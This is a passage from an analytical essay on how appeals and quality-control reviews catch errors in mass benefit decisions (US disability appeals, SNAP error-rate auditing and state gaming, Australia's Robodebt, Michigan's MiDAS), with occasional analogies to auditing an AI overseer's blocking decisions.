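The Council first turned SSA's rules into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes, showing which questions a judge must settle to reach each one. It then used the tree to build an electronic questionnaire for the staff who analyse appealed decisions. The questionnaire has more than 500 questions, but analysts answer only those that fit the case. They check whether the judge dealt with every issue the rules required, and the tree allows for the judge's own assessment of the evidence.

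Council members also listed why they remanded cases. According to Ho and colleagues, they identified 156 specific errors, sorted them into ten groups that follow the steps of the disability test, and gave each one a number. From March 2009 staff also entered the reasons federal courts gave for remands, and from 2011 they recorded faults in decisions that granted benefits.

A company could do the same when people overturn its AI overseer's decisions. If one reviewer writes "only clearing the cache" and another writes "harmless clean-up", a count of their comments will show two different problems. If both reviewers used the same code for temporary files mistaken for user data, engineers could see within days how often the overseer makes that mistake.

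Once the Council had the codes, its staff drew heat maps, which are tables in which darker cells mark more frequent errors. The invented example below shows the number of errors per 100 refusals reviewed.

| Error | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not explain the weight given to a doctor's opinion | 14 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Misjudged what the applicant's old job required | 2 | 3 | 19 | 2 |

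Judge C probably needs training on how to assess old jobs. All four judges have trouble with doctors' opinions, which suggests that the rule is unclear or that SSA has explained it badly.

Heat maps of court remands are harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) includes one showing the reasons each district court cited. A dark cell may mean that local SSA judges often make the error cited, or that the local court is especially strict about it. SSA executives presented such data at conferences of federal judges, most of whom had never seen detailed figures on their own decisions.

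### From counts to training and clearer rules

In 2011 SSA introduced a web tool called How MI Doing, which shows judges how many cases they have decided, how often the Council remands them and why. It links the most common reasons for remand to training modules. The Council assumed that most errors were honest, and its reviews supported this. Judges had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to a result the rules allowed, and without feedback they had no way to tell which shortcuts were faulty.

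The Council can be wrong too, and a judge may dispute a remand. The complaint goes first to the Council judge who ordered the remand. If the two judges still disagree, a panel of two managers from each side considers the case. Judges have a reason to complain because their quality statistics reflect successful complaints. The Council needs this check because a mistaken remand now also counts against a judge and may send them to the wrong training.

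When many judges made the same error, staff looked for the cause in the rules. They researched the history of unclear policies, proposed new wording and made hundreds of changes to the manual for hearings and appeals. Judges had persistent difficulty assessing applicants' accounts of their own pain, which SSA's rules treated as a question of "credibility". SSA asked the Administrative Conference how to make these assessments more consistent and reduce the remands they caused. In March 2016 SSA stopped using the term "credibility" and issued a ruling on how to assess the intensity and persistence of symptoms.

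A clearer rule can prevent errors even in claims that nobody appeals. Appeals that only correct individual cases may leave a faulty rule in place, as they did with Australia's automated welfare debts.

When a pattern in the data is hard to explain, SSA can order a focused review of an issue, an office or a single judge. A team of attorneys reads 60 or more decisions after the deadline for changing them has passed, studies some in depth and reports to senior managers. Even if the attorneys conclude that a judge wrongly granted a claim, the payments continue, except in rare cases such as suspected fraud. SSA keeps these reviews separate from the outcomes of claims because of its past experience combining the two.

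### The Bellmon reviews

In 1980 SSA's judges granted 58% of the claims they decided, up from 42% in 1970. Congress doubted the quality of these decisions and passed the Bellmon Amendment, which required SSA to review them. SSA first reviewed judges who granted an unusually large share of claims. A judge could avoid this review by denying more claims, whether or not the claimants were disabled.

An association of judges sued, arguing that the reviews interfered with their independence. In 1984 a federal court criticised SSA's "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates" and suggested that the agency may have cared more about reducing the number of grants than about improving decisions.

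By then SSA had already changed its method. It had first switched to picking judges by how often the Council corrected their decisions in a national random sample, which came closer to measuring errors. In June 1982 it stopped singling out judges altogether. Under a later SSA regulation, when a review can change the result, the Council may select cases at random or by issue, but not by judge or hearing office. A focused review may examine one judge because it doesn't change the decisions.

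Sampling by issue is fairer to applicants, since two people with the same kind of claim are equally likely to have a grant reopened, whichever judge they had. It also catches mistakes that many judges make, even those whose grant rates look normal. But an error peculiar to one judge may take longer to find. Ho and colleagues add that judges may take more care over the issues they expect the Council to sample and less over the rest.

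Judges may still have been under some pressure to refuse claims. In the 2011 fiscal year the Council's new quality division began to review random samples of 3,500 to 7,100 unappealed decisions a year, most of them grants. This made sense as a supplement to appeals, but it left out refusals that applicants had not appealed, so a judge who wrongly refused someone unlikely to appeal was unlikely to be corrected. In 2013 the Administrative Conference recommended that the Council review both grants and unappealed refusals.

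An AI overseer has no judicial independence to protect, so a company can single out one model or prompt for review. But the company would repeat the Bellmon mistake if its engineers checked only the approvals of whichever overseer approves the most. The only errors they could find would be wrongful approvals, so their corrections would make that overseer block more.

### Software that checks drafts

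In 2015, SSA attorney Kurt Glaze proposed Insight, a program that looks for likely errors in written decisions. Analysts at the Council have had it since late 2017, and judges and decision writers since late 2018. The judges and writers can use it before they issue a decision, when an error is easiest to fix. SSA wanted Insight to improve the quality, consistency and speed of decisions, according to an audit by the agency's inspector general, *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019).

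Insight extracts the findings from a draft, combines them with the agency's records on the applicant, and runs about 30 checks, some with fixed rules and some with machine learning. It can flag a draft that cites a nonexistent regulation, applies an age rule that does not fit the applicant's date of birth, or says the applicant could do a certain job but describes a limitation that would rule that job out. The user decides what to do about each warning.

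The program depends on the earlier work on rules and codes. Judges write 98% of their decisions with a standard template, so Insight can find each step of the disability test in a predictable place. The Council's definition of a good decision also gave the developers something definite to check for.

Insight's main weakness is that it reads the decision but not the medical evidence. A draft that misreports a doctor's findings could pass every check if it is internally consistent. An AI judge that reads only an agent's summary of its work would have the same weakness.

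The Council also tried a statistical model that predicted which pending cases would end in an award, so that staff could deal with those first. The model predicted awards in 10% of cases, but the usual rate was 2.5–3%, so at most about three in ten of those predictions could have been right. This was good enough for ordering a queue. SSA did not show the predictions to the people deciding the cases, to avoid influencing them.

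### Did decisions improve?

Ray and Lubbers support their claim of success with yearly figures from 2010 to 2014.

| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council remands, as a share of the cases it closed | 21.8% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Appeals to court, as a share of decisions open to appeal | 16.2% | 15.1% | 13.0% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Court remands, as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 43.7% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

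This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so it is much weaker evidence than the veterans' study, which used a random draw. The Council's remand rate fell by a third, but the Council both ran the programme and judged the results. Between 2011 and 2013, the number of appeals it processed per employee rose from about 100 to 146. The remand rate may have fallen because judges made fewer mistakes, or because analysts had less time for each case and found fewer of them.

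The court remand rate is a better test because the courts had no stake in the programme. It fell for three years and then returned almost to where it had started, which leaves little outside evidence of a lasting improvement. But one bad year does not prove that the programme failed, especially as the rate compares a year's remands with the same year's new cases, and many of the remands concern older cases.

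In 2014, SSA's inspector general also reported that, among judges who decided many cases and granted most of them, the share of decisions with quality problems fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. However, these judges had extreme records, which often become more ordinary without any intervention.

Ray and Lubbers say that SSA made great progress in reducing inconsistency among both very generous and very strict judges. Krent and Morris's figures, which are limited to the programme's early years, show a fall only in the share of very generous judges. The share who granted more than 80% of claims fell from 9% in 2009 to 4% in 2011, while the share who granted less than 30% went from 5% to 6%. Judges as a group became stricter, with the average grant rate falling from 59% to 53%, but the spread between them stayed about the same.

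No one has rigorously evaluated Insight. SSA's internal studies found that people who used it did better work and processed cases more efficiently. But in the first trial, in early 2017, staff chose whether to use it, so the volunteers may have been more careful or more comfortable with software than their colleagues. Most survey respondents thought its warnings were accurate. Ho and colleagues note that the inspector general recommended in 2019 that SSA develop measures of the program's effect.

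That effect would be difficult to measure now from yearly totals. NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives, reports in *Inspector General's Report on Administrative Law Judges* (2023) that judges' decisions fell by nearly half between 2018 and 2022, while the number of judges fell by 25%. Each judge therefore decided about a third fewer cases, and many hearings had moved to telephone or video. If decisions improved in those years, the extra time per case might explain the improvement as well as Insight does. SSA could have separated the two effects by first giving Insight to a randomly chosen half of its hearing offices.

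### What the federal courts can see

The court remand rate is independent of SSA, but it doesn't directly measure SSA's errors. In a 2016 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus argue that courts would remand a sizeable number of cases even if SSA and the courts both did their jobs well. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* points out that a court can give one claim the kind of attention that an overloaded agency cannot. With more time for each claim, a court will find more faults.

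SSA's judges and federal judges also see different cases. An SSA judge may have read dozens of letters in which the same doctor describes different patients in the same words, and may give the next one little weight. A federal judge who sees only that letter may see an unexplained refusal to believe a doctor. The SSA judge may be right about the doctor or may have become too cynical. A court cannot easily tell which is true from a single file, but SSA could compare all the cases in which that doctor gave evidence.

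SSA rarely appeals when it loses a disability case in court, because it needs approval from a long chain of officials that ends with the Solicitor General. Federal appeal courts receive about 650 disability appeals a year, and in 2014 SSA brought only one of them. Claimants' lawyers choose the strongest cases to appeal, so the law in those courts probably shifts in claimants' favour. If an AI company let users appeal but assigned nobody to contest wrongful reversals, the precedents guiding its later reviews could similarly shift in users' favour.

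The chance of a remand also depends on where the applicant lives. Federal courts in Brooklyn sent back about 70% of cases, and those in Little Rock about 20%. Which regional appeal court a district falls under accounts for about 45% of the variation between districts. Gelbach and Marcus suspect that some SSA offices also produce weaker decisions than others, but they lacked the data to test this. An office's remand rate is therefore a poor basis for ranking its judges unless SSA compares it with the rates of offices under the same court.

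Remands still matter to the people who win them. About two-thirds of the claims that district courts remand result in payment, according to figures that Krent and Morris cite. Some of those applicants may have won because they submitted new evidence after the remand, but many remands probably do more than make a judge explain the same refusal better.

The reasons courts give for a remand can also help judges who have never had a case remanded on the same point. At least one SSA hearing office sends its staff regular summaries of district court decisions. Many of them told researchers that the summaries had improved their work, though a fall in the office's remand rate relative to other offices under the same court would be stronger evidence.

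## Food assistance: checking the reviewers by reviewing a sample again

The Board of Veterans' Appeals published an accuracy rate that depended on how lenient its own reviewers were. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, has a formal safeguard against lenient reviewers. States check a sample of their own decisions, federal staff recheck part of that sample, and the official error rate includes a correction for the difference. For years the safeguard worked badly because states earned money for low error rates and controlled much of what the federal staff saw.

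SNAP helps low-income households buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets, while the federal government pays for the benefits. The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), supervises the states.

### Two reviews and a correction

Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. State reviewers work out what each household should have received and record any overpayment or underpayment. The federal Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) then rechecks a random part of the sample. In fiscal year 2011, it rechecked 20,022 of the states' 51,959 cases, according to *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015), an audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General.

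The correction formula appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of State agency program performance*. For overpayments it is

$$y' = y + b\,(X - x)$$

Here $X$ is the average overpayment that state reviewers found in their full sample, and $x$ is the average they found in the cases that FNS rechecked. The federal reviewers' average for those rechecked cases is $y$. The slope $b$ is how much the federal finding tends to rise when the state's finding rises by a dollar. FNS repeats the calculation for underpayments, divides both results by the average benefit and adds them together. If one family gets $100 too much and another gets $100 too little, the rate therefore counts $200 of error.

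Suppose a cheap reviewer checks 1,000 cases and finds errors in 4% of them. A trusted reviewer then rechecks 200 of the cases, chosen at random, and finds errors in 6%, while the cheap reviewer had found errors in 4% of the same 200. The cheap reviewer's error rate was two percentage points too low for those 200 cases and probably about as far off for the rest, so the corrected estimate is $4 + (6-4) = 6\%$. The federal formula gives the same answer for any value of $b$, because $X$ and $x$ are equal.

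The 800 cases that only the cheap reviewer read show whether the 200 were typical. If the cheap reviewer had found errors in 5% of the 200 and the trusted reviewer in 7%, the 200 would have been slightly worse than average. With $b=1$, the formula adjusts for this and again gives 6%.

The more closely the two reviewers agree, the more precision this adds. The trusted reviewer's 12 errors in 200 cases would give a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points on their own. If those 12 include all 8 that the cheap reviewer found, the combined estimate has a margin of about 2.3 points, the same as about 420 trusted reviews would give. If the reviewers agree on only two errors, the cheap reviews add almost nothing. The same correction works when an AI judge is the cheap reviewer and people are the trusted ones, and a company then needs fewer human labels the more closely the judge agrees with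 them.

The corrected estimate is right only if the trusted reviewer rechecks a random selection of cases, the cheap reviewer treated those cases like any others, and the trusted reviewer is accurate. If both reviewers depend on the same incomplete files, they will miss the same errors. Suppose 10% of cases contain errors, but only six in ten of those errors can be found from the files. The trusted reviewer will find errors in 6% of cases, and nothing in the data will show that the estimate is too low.

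When the conditions hold, a state gains nothing from lenient reviewers. Even if the state's reviewers overlook half of all errors, the federal reviewers find those errors in the subsample and the formula adds them back to the state's rate. A state can lower its official rate without paying people more accurately only by changing what the federal reviewers see or removing cases with errors from the sample.

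### Bonuses for a low rate

States had a financial reason to try. From 2004 to the time of the 2015 audit, FNS paid them more than $220 million in bonuses for low or improved error rates and charged almost $27 million in penalties. A state is liable for a penalty if, for at least the second year in a row, there is a 95% probability that its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. The penalty is

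$$0.10 \times (\text{error rate} - 6\%) \times \text{benefits issued}$$

A state that issued $2 billion in benefits with a 12% error rate would owe $12 million. State employees decided whether a case counted as an error, so their decisions could bring their own state a penalty or a bonus.

In the 2013 fiscal year the national rate fell to 3.2%, the lowest in the programme's history. Part of the decline came from changes in what counted as an error. Reviewers ignore differences below a dollar threshold, which FNS raised from $25 to $50 in 2012, so a $40 overpayment no longer counted. Congress later set the threshold at $37, with yearly adjustments. It had reached $58 by July 2026, according to No Kid Hungry (2026), a campaign against child hunger.

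### How states made errors disappear

The Inspector General found that all eight states it examined had used private consultants or error review committees to reduce the errors their reviewers had found. FNS allowed the committees to study errors and plan improvements, but not to rework individual cases. In practice, the committees and consultants looked for reasons to make particular errors smaller.

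In one case, a reviewer found that a household had received too much because its income was higher than reported. The reviewer then helped the household find unclaimed prescription costs to offset the income. In another case, a reviewer cut an error from $91 to $74 by averaging in extra pay slips. A committee reduced a $164 overpayment to $84, partly by asking about childcare costs. FNS policy barred reviewers from seeking out unreported information to offset an error.

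Some of these households may have had the extra costs. But reviewers did not search as hard when a case looked correct, and a one-sided search lowers the measured error rate even if every change it produces is right. Suppose 60 of 1,000 cases contain errors. A reviewer catches 48 of them, misses 12, and wrongly marks 12 correct cases as errors, so the measured rate is 6%, the same as the true rate. A committee then rechecks only the 60 marked cases and clears the 12 correct ones. The measured rate falls to 4.8%, below the true rate, because nobody looked for the 12 missed errors. A company would introduce the same bias if it asked for a second opinion only when an auditor said its AI overseer was wrong.

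Reported error rates dropped sharply in the seven audited states that hired consultants.

| State | Fiscal year of hiring | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 2004 | 8.77% | 4.94% |
| Nebraska | 2005 | 5.60% | 4.45% |
| Florida | 2007 | 8.59% | 4.15% |
| Wisconsin | 2009 | 7.38% | 1.11% |
| Texas | 2010 | 6.90% | 2.13% |
| Maryland | 2012 | 6.06% | 3.40% |
| Vermont | 2014 | 9.66% | 2.58% (not yet official) |

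The average fall was 55%, or 52% after allowing for the national trend. FNS objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. The auditors replied that they had found no evidence that training or better computer systems explained such sudden drops. States may also have hired consultants after an unusually bad year, in which case some improvement was likely anyway.

The committees' records are better evidence because they show the same cases before and after committee review. One state sent 53 error cases to its committee, which reduced or removed the errors in 16 and brought the state's error rate down from 3.45% to 2.91%. In another state, changes to 10 of 40 cases cut the rate from 2.23% to 1.89%. Each committee lowered its state's rate by about 15%, much less than the average drop in the table. The rest of that average drop may reflect other techniques that states did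 not record, as well as real improvements.

Some state reviewers objected to the methods. Officials in two states said they had needed a consultant to keep up with states that already had one. One programme director called the bias "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

### Why the federal recheck missed it

The federal reviewers should have caught much of this, but they generally worked from documents the states had chosen to send. The Inspector General examined a random sample of 60 federal rechecks and found that none was a full, independent review. In 27 of the 60, the federal reviewer had accepted a state finding that was unsupported, questionable or wrong.

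In one of these cases, a state recorded a woman's monthly income as $1,751. The papers it sent to FNS showed that her uncle also gave her between $350 and $500 a month, which should have counted as income. The federal reviewer still approved the state's figure.

FNS complained that the auditors had sampled only 60 of 3,167 cases, or less than 2%. As with the Board's samples, the number of cases matters more than the fraction. A sample of 60 puts the share of inadequate rechecks between about a third and 58%. The audit shows less about how much bias resulted, since a poorly documented finding can still be correct. The auditors judged the state's determination incorrect in 10 of the 60 cases.

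Dropping cases was another way to avoid the correction. FNS draws its subsample from the reviews that states have completed, so federal reviewers never see a case that a state drops. The regulations adjust for missing cases only if a state completes less than 98% of its required sample. Suppose a state must review 1,000 cases, 60 of which contain errors, and its staff drop 20 of those 60. The measured rate falls from 6% to 4.1%, with no adjustment. If they drop 30, it falls to 3.1%, and FNS adds twice the standard error multiplied by the missing share, or about 0.03 percentage points. That adjustment would be reasonable if cases went missing by chance. USDA (2013) reported that completion rates had fallen over the previous few decades and remained below its target.

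To prevent this, the auditors wanted reviewers to verify every part of a case with documents or outside contacts. FNS replied that this requirement would cause states to drop more cases, giving them more chances to hide errors. A stricter standard of proof makes each completed review more reliable, but it may also make the completed reviews a less representative sample.

### A year without a national rate

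FNS had begun examining the quality of the data in 2014, before the audit came out. It found problems in 42 of the 53 state agencies, and USDA could not calculate a national error rate for fiscal year 2015, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. USDA published rates only for the 11 agencies whose data it could validate and paid bonuses to 10 of them.

The Justice Department pursued states under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements. Virginia settled first, in April 2017, for just over $7 million. Wisconsin then agreed to pay $6,991,905. The Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* lists six improper practices that the state admitted. They included discouraging households from cooperating so that reviewers could drop error cases, asking leading questions to get the answers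 reviewers wanted, leaving verifying information out of the files sent to USDA, and contesting every disagreement with federal reviewers. These practices exploited the weakest points of the correction by removing errors from the sample or keeping them out of the federal findings.

By 2021 the government had recovered more than $67 million through settlements with eight state agencies and Julie Osnes Consulting, the firm that had advised Wisconsin, according to the Department of Justice's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million*. Among the settlements with published terms, Florida paid the most, $17.5 million, and also agreed to give up $14.7 million in bonuses, according to the department's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*. The consultant and her firm paid $751,571. Unlike Wisconsin's, the Florida and Tennessee settlements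 resolved allegations only, with no finding of liability.

USDA rewrote its handbook for reviewers, trained state and federal staff, and required states with faulty procedures to correct them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, FNS must now also examine at least two states' quality control systems a year where practicable. At that minimum pace, examining all 53 agencies would take more than 26 years.

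Current regulations still have states review first and FNS recheck a subsample, despite recommendations to change this. In 1987 a National Academy panel recommended that federal staff do all the reviews, because state reviewers had a conflict of interest. The auditors repeated the idea in 2015 and suggested an independent contractor as an alternative. FNS agreed to reconsider the idea, but pointed to a 1989 Urban Institute study that had found no strong evidence that error rates would differ and had estimated that federal reviews would cost the government 16% more. The auditors noted that the study was done before states began hiring consultants.

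The national rate was 10.93% in the 2024 fiscal year, more than three times the 2013 figure, according to USDA (2025). Stricter reviewing probably explains part of the increase, but states may also have paid benefits less accurately. The published rates don't show how much each contributed. FNS could have measured the change in strictness by having its current staff review a random sample of the 2013 files again.

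### The 2025 law

A budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025 ties far more money to the error rate. From October 2027, states with error rates of 6% or more will pay part of the cost of benefits for the first time. Their share will be 5% for rates from 6% to 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to 10%, and 15% above that. The state in the earlier example, with $2 billion in benefits and a 12% error rate, would owe $300 million a year, compared with a penalty of $12 million under the older rule.

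Small differences in the measured rate can therefore be very expensive. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute that opposes the cost share, projects costs from the 2024 rates. Colorado's rate was 9.97%, which would cost it about $130 million a year. At 10%, it would owe about $195 million.

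In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (The Hamilton Project), Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) found that states' costs will fluctuate considerably from year to year by chance alone. They note that the state samples are small and that the older penalties allowed for this by using the lower end of the confidence interval. The new rule uses the estimate itself. For the first year, states may choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates, which reduces the effect of one unlucky sample.

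The law also postpones the cost for states with very high error rates. A state at 13.33% or above in the 2025 fiscal year pays nothing in the first year, while a state at 13.2% pays 15% unless its 2026 rate is better. A state just below 13.33% could temporarily save money by making more mistakes.

Nobody can yet tell whether the law has made payments more accurate. The national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, slightly lower than the year before (USDA, 2026). But APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, points out that the year ended less than three months after the law passed, so the figure mostly reflects earlier work. Nine states had error rates low enough to owe nothing in the first year (Lieb, 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*).

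AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, which defends the cost share, reports that states have begun to tighten their eligibility checks. Opponents of the cost share agree, but fear that the checks are driving away people who qualify. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, Turman (2026) urged Congress on December 2 not to use a pending farm bill to delay the cost share.

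### Families who get nothing

The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits. It includes underpayments, so a state has some reason to avoid them. But a family that the state wrongly turns away is not in the sample. FNS estimates a separate negative case error rate for decisions to refuse or stop benefits, but neither the penalty formula nor the new cost share uses it.

A state can therefore lower its payment error rate by losing the households whose benefits are hardest to calculate. Suppose 1,000 households receive equal benefits, and 100 of them have irregular wages. The state pays 30% of the money in error for those 100 and 5% for the other 900, so its overall error rate is 7.5%. If the state demands so much paperwork that all 100 give up, the rate falls to 5% and the state owes nothing, even though it calculates benefits no more accurately than before.

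The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that about one in three applicants is refused for not completing the process rather than for being ineligible.

SNAP caseloads have fallen quickly since the law passed, dropping 9.9% nationally between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Corinth (2026) in *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*. Corinth also reports the concern that states are cutting off eligible households to reduce their error rates. The law also narrowed eligibility and extended work requirements, so the total does not show how much of the drop came from the cost share.

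Arizona's figures are somewhat more informative. Its caseload fell 25% between July and November 2025, and the number of children fell slightly more than the number of adults. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that the wider work requirement for adults without dependants therefore cannot be the main cause. Tighter paperwork is a plausible explanation, but the figures do not show how many of those who left still qualified.

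FNS must publish the payment and negative case error rates for the 2026 fiscal year, the first full year under the law, by the end of June 2027. If the payment error rate falls while the negative case error rate rises, states will probably have reduced one kind of error by making more of the other. The negative case error rate may also understate the harm, because reviewers only check whether each refusal followed the programme's rules. Those rules can allow a state to refuse a family that missed an interview or a deadline, even when its income was low enough to qualify.

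## Australia's automated welfare debts: appeals that did not change the rule

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, using a calculation that could not show whether they owed anything. When people appealed, an independent tribunal usually rejected the calculation. The government dealt with the debts of the people who won but kept using the same method for everyone else, whereas the US Social Security Administration used its remands to find faulty rules.

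The scheme became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services ran it, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind it. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined what officials in both departments had known.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures came from employers and covered a whole year or a period of employment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme used those figures. A computer divided a person's annual income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, Human Services invited the person to prove they had not under-reported. If they did not, the department demanded repayment.

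In a simplified example, a woman earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights, she correctly reports no earnings and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The computer therefore treats her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight when she was out of work. That income would have cut her benefit by $0.5 \times (1000-100) = \$450$ a fortnight, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights, which becomes her debt. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

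The calculation would have been correct if her employer had recorded the dates she worked and the computer had averaged her pay over only those dates. The computer often used the employer's dates, but these could be wrong. Averaging also overstates income in any fortnight when a person earns less than their average, so someone whose pay varied could be given a debt even if they had reported every dollar.

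The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which reprints parts of the inquiry's findings. Before the scheme, compliance officers had examined each file and used their legal powers to get information from employers. Under it, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The trial suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

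### What the tribunal decided

A person who disputed a debt could ask Human Services to review it and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made a case public.

On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged annual income was not enough evidence to prove an overpayment. He told Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a Human Services lawyer found no legal error in the ruling and no grounds for appeal. Human Services did not appeal, but it continued to average income.

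Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, and other members reached similar conclusions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Commission's count of tribunal decisions going back to 2016, in which 431 rejected debts because they rested on averaging and 114 accepted averaging. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, told Parliament there were 424 rejections in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

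By the Commission's count, the tribunal rejected averaging in 431 of these cases, or 79%. That is not the error rate for all the debts, and some of those 431 people may still have owed money, because a member could find the evidence inadequate without knowing the true amount. But the members were objecting to the method, which Human Services was also using on people who never appealed. The government eventually repaid about 381,000 people, roughly 700 for every tribunal decision in the count. Even if the tribunal had decided every appeal correctly, its rulings would have directly helped very few of them.

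Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, told the Commission that she had never read Carney's March ruling and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions a year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The volume was a real difficulty, but it doesn't explain the failure, because the department already had a document summarising the tribunal's decisions on the scheme. Bundy had sent it to the chief counsel in April 2017, and an updated version in May mentioned Carney's ruling. The department had found the cases that mattered, but no procedure required anyone to reconsider averaging because of them.

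In 2018 Social Services started an appeal against another adverse ruling, then dropped it. A lawyer advising on that case had noted that an appeal would make the question of legality public.

### How the scheme survived other checks

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the scheme in early 2017. Social Services had held legal advice since 2014 that averaging, used this way, was unlawful. Officials first withheld this advice from the Ombudsman, then provided it with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

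In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and Human Services recalculated it within days. Deanna Amato sued in June. In both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. Correcting one person's debt can protect a faulty rule because it may leave the court with no dispute to decide.

The litigation forced the government to get advice from its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November, two years and eight months after Carney's ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income.

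The government repaid $746 million and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. It also settled a class action, which distributed about $112 million in 2022. SBS notes that this settlement came before the Royal Commission uncovered new information. The claimants' lawyers appealed, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered. The average payment would therefore be about $3,800.

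In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

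These findings limit what the case can show about appeals in general, because the Ombudsman might have stopped the scheme in 2017 if it had been given honest answers. But the tribunal's rulings could have so little effect without anyone lying, because Human Services could treat each one as a decision about one person.

### Michigan looks back at its old decisions

Michigan's unemployment agency also automated its accusations against benefit claimants, but it later re-examined its past decisions, including those nobody had appealed. From October 2013 it used MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS could spread the quarterly pay an employer reported evenly across the weeks of that quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income. The agency sent people a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to answer within ten days as fraud. Penalties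 could reach four times the overpayment.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. Claimants had sued in federal court, and the agency reviewed its old cases as part of a settlement. In August 2017 it announced that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone had been wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong too. In total, about 44,000 fraud findings were wrong, or 70% of the cases reviewed.

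The review covered whole groups of cases, so its error rates did not depend on who had appealed. The agency was reviewing its own decisions and had reason to find few mistakes, which makes such a high figure more credible. A case counted as "wrong" if the agency withdrew the finding of fraud, though some of these people had still received too much money by mistake. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the staff helped, because the agency had not assigned cases to people or to the computer at random.

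### Proof, notice and publication

Both agencies made accused people disprove a computer's inference and counted silence against them. Michigan's error rates suggest that silence is weak evidence. Robodebt shows that the burden can be unfair even to people who respond, because many recipients no longer had pay records that Human Services could have obtained.

Better notice would probably have helped more in Michigan than in Australia, because people in Michigan could lose a case without knowing it existed. An Australian who opened the letter at once might still have been unable to find five-year-old payslips. An AI company that lets users appeal a block should tell them what the overseer flagged and fetch any logs it holds rather than ask users for them.

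Only the Australian case offers much evidence about the effects of publishing rulings. Because first-tier rulings were secret, a person appealing in 2018 could not cite Carney's reasoning, and another tribunal member might never see it. Human Services knew about the rulings but did not tell the tribunal about them. Publishing them could have helped lawyers and journalists find the pattern, but would not have obliged the department to act on it.

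Michigan's review reached people who had never complained, which Australian appeals could not do. The review required a lawsuit and came years after many people had paid.

### Does one ruling bind the next case?

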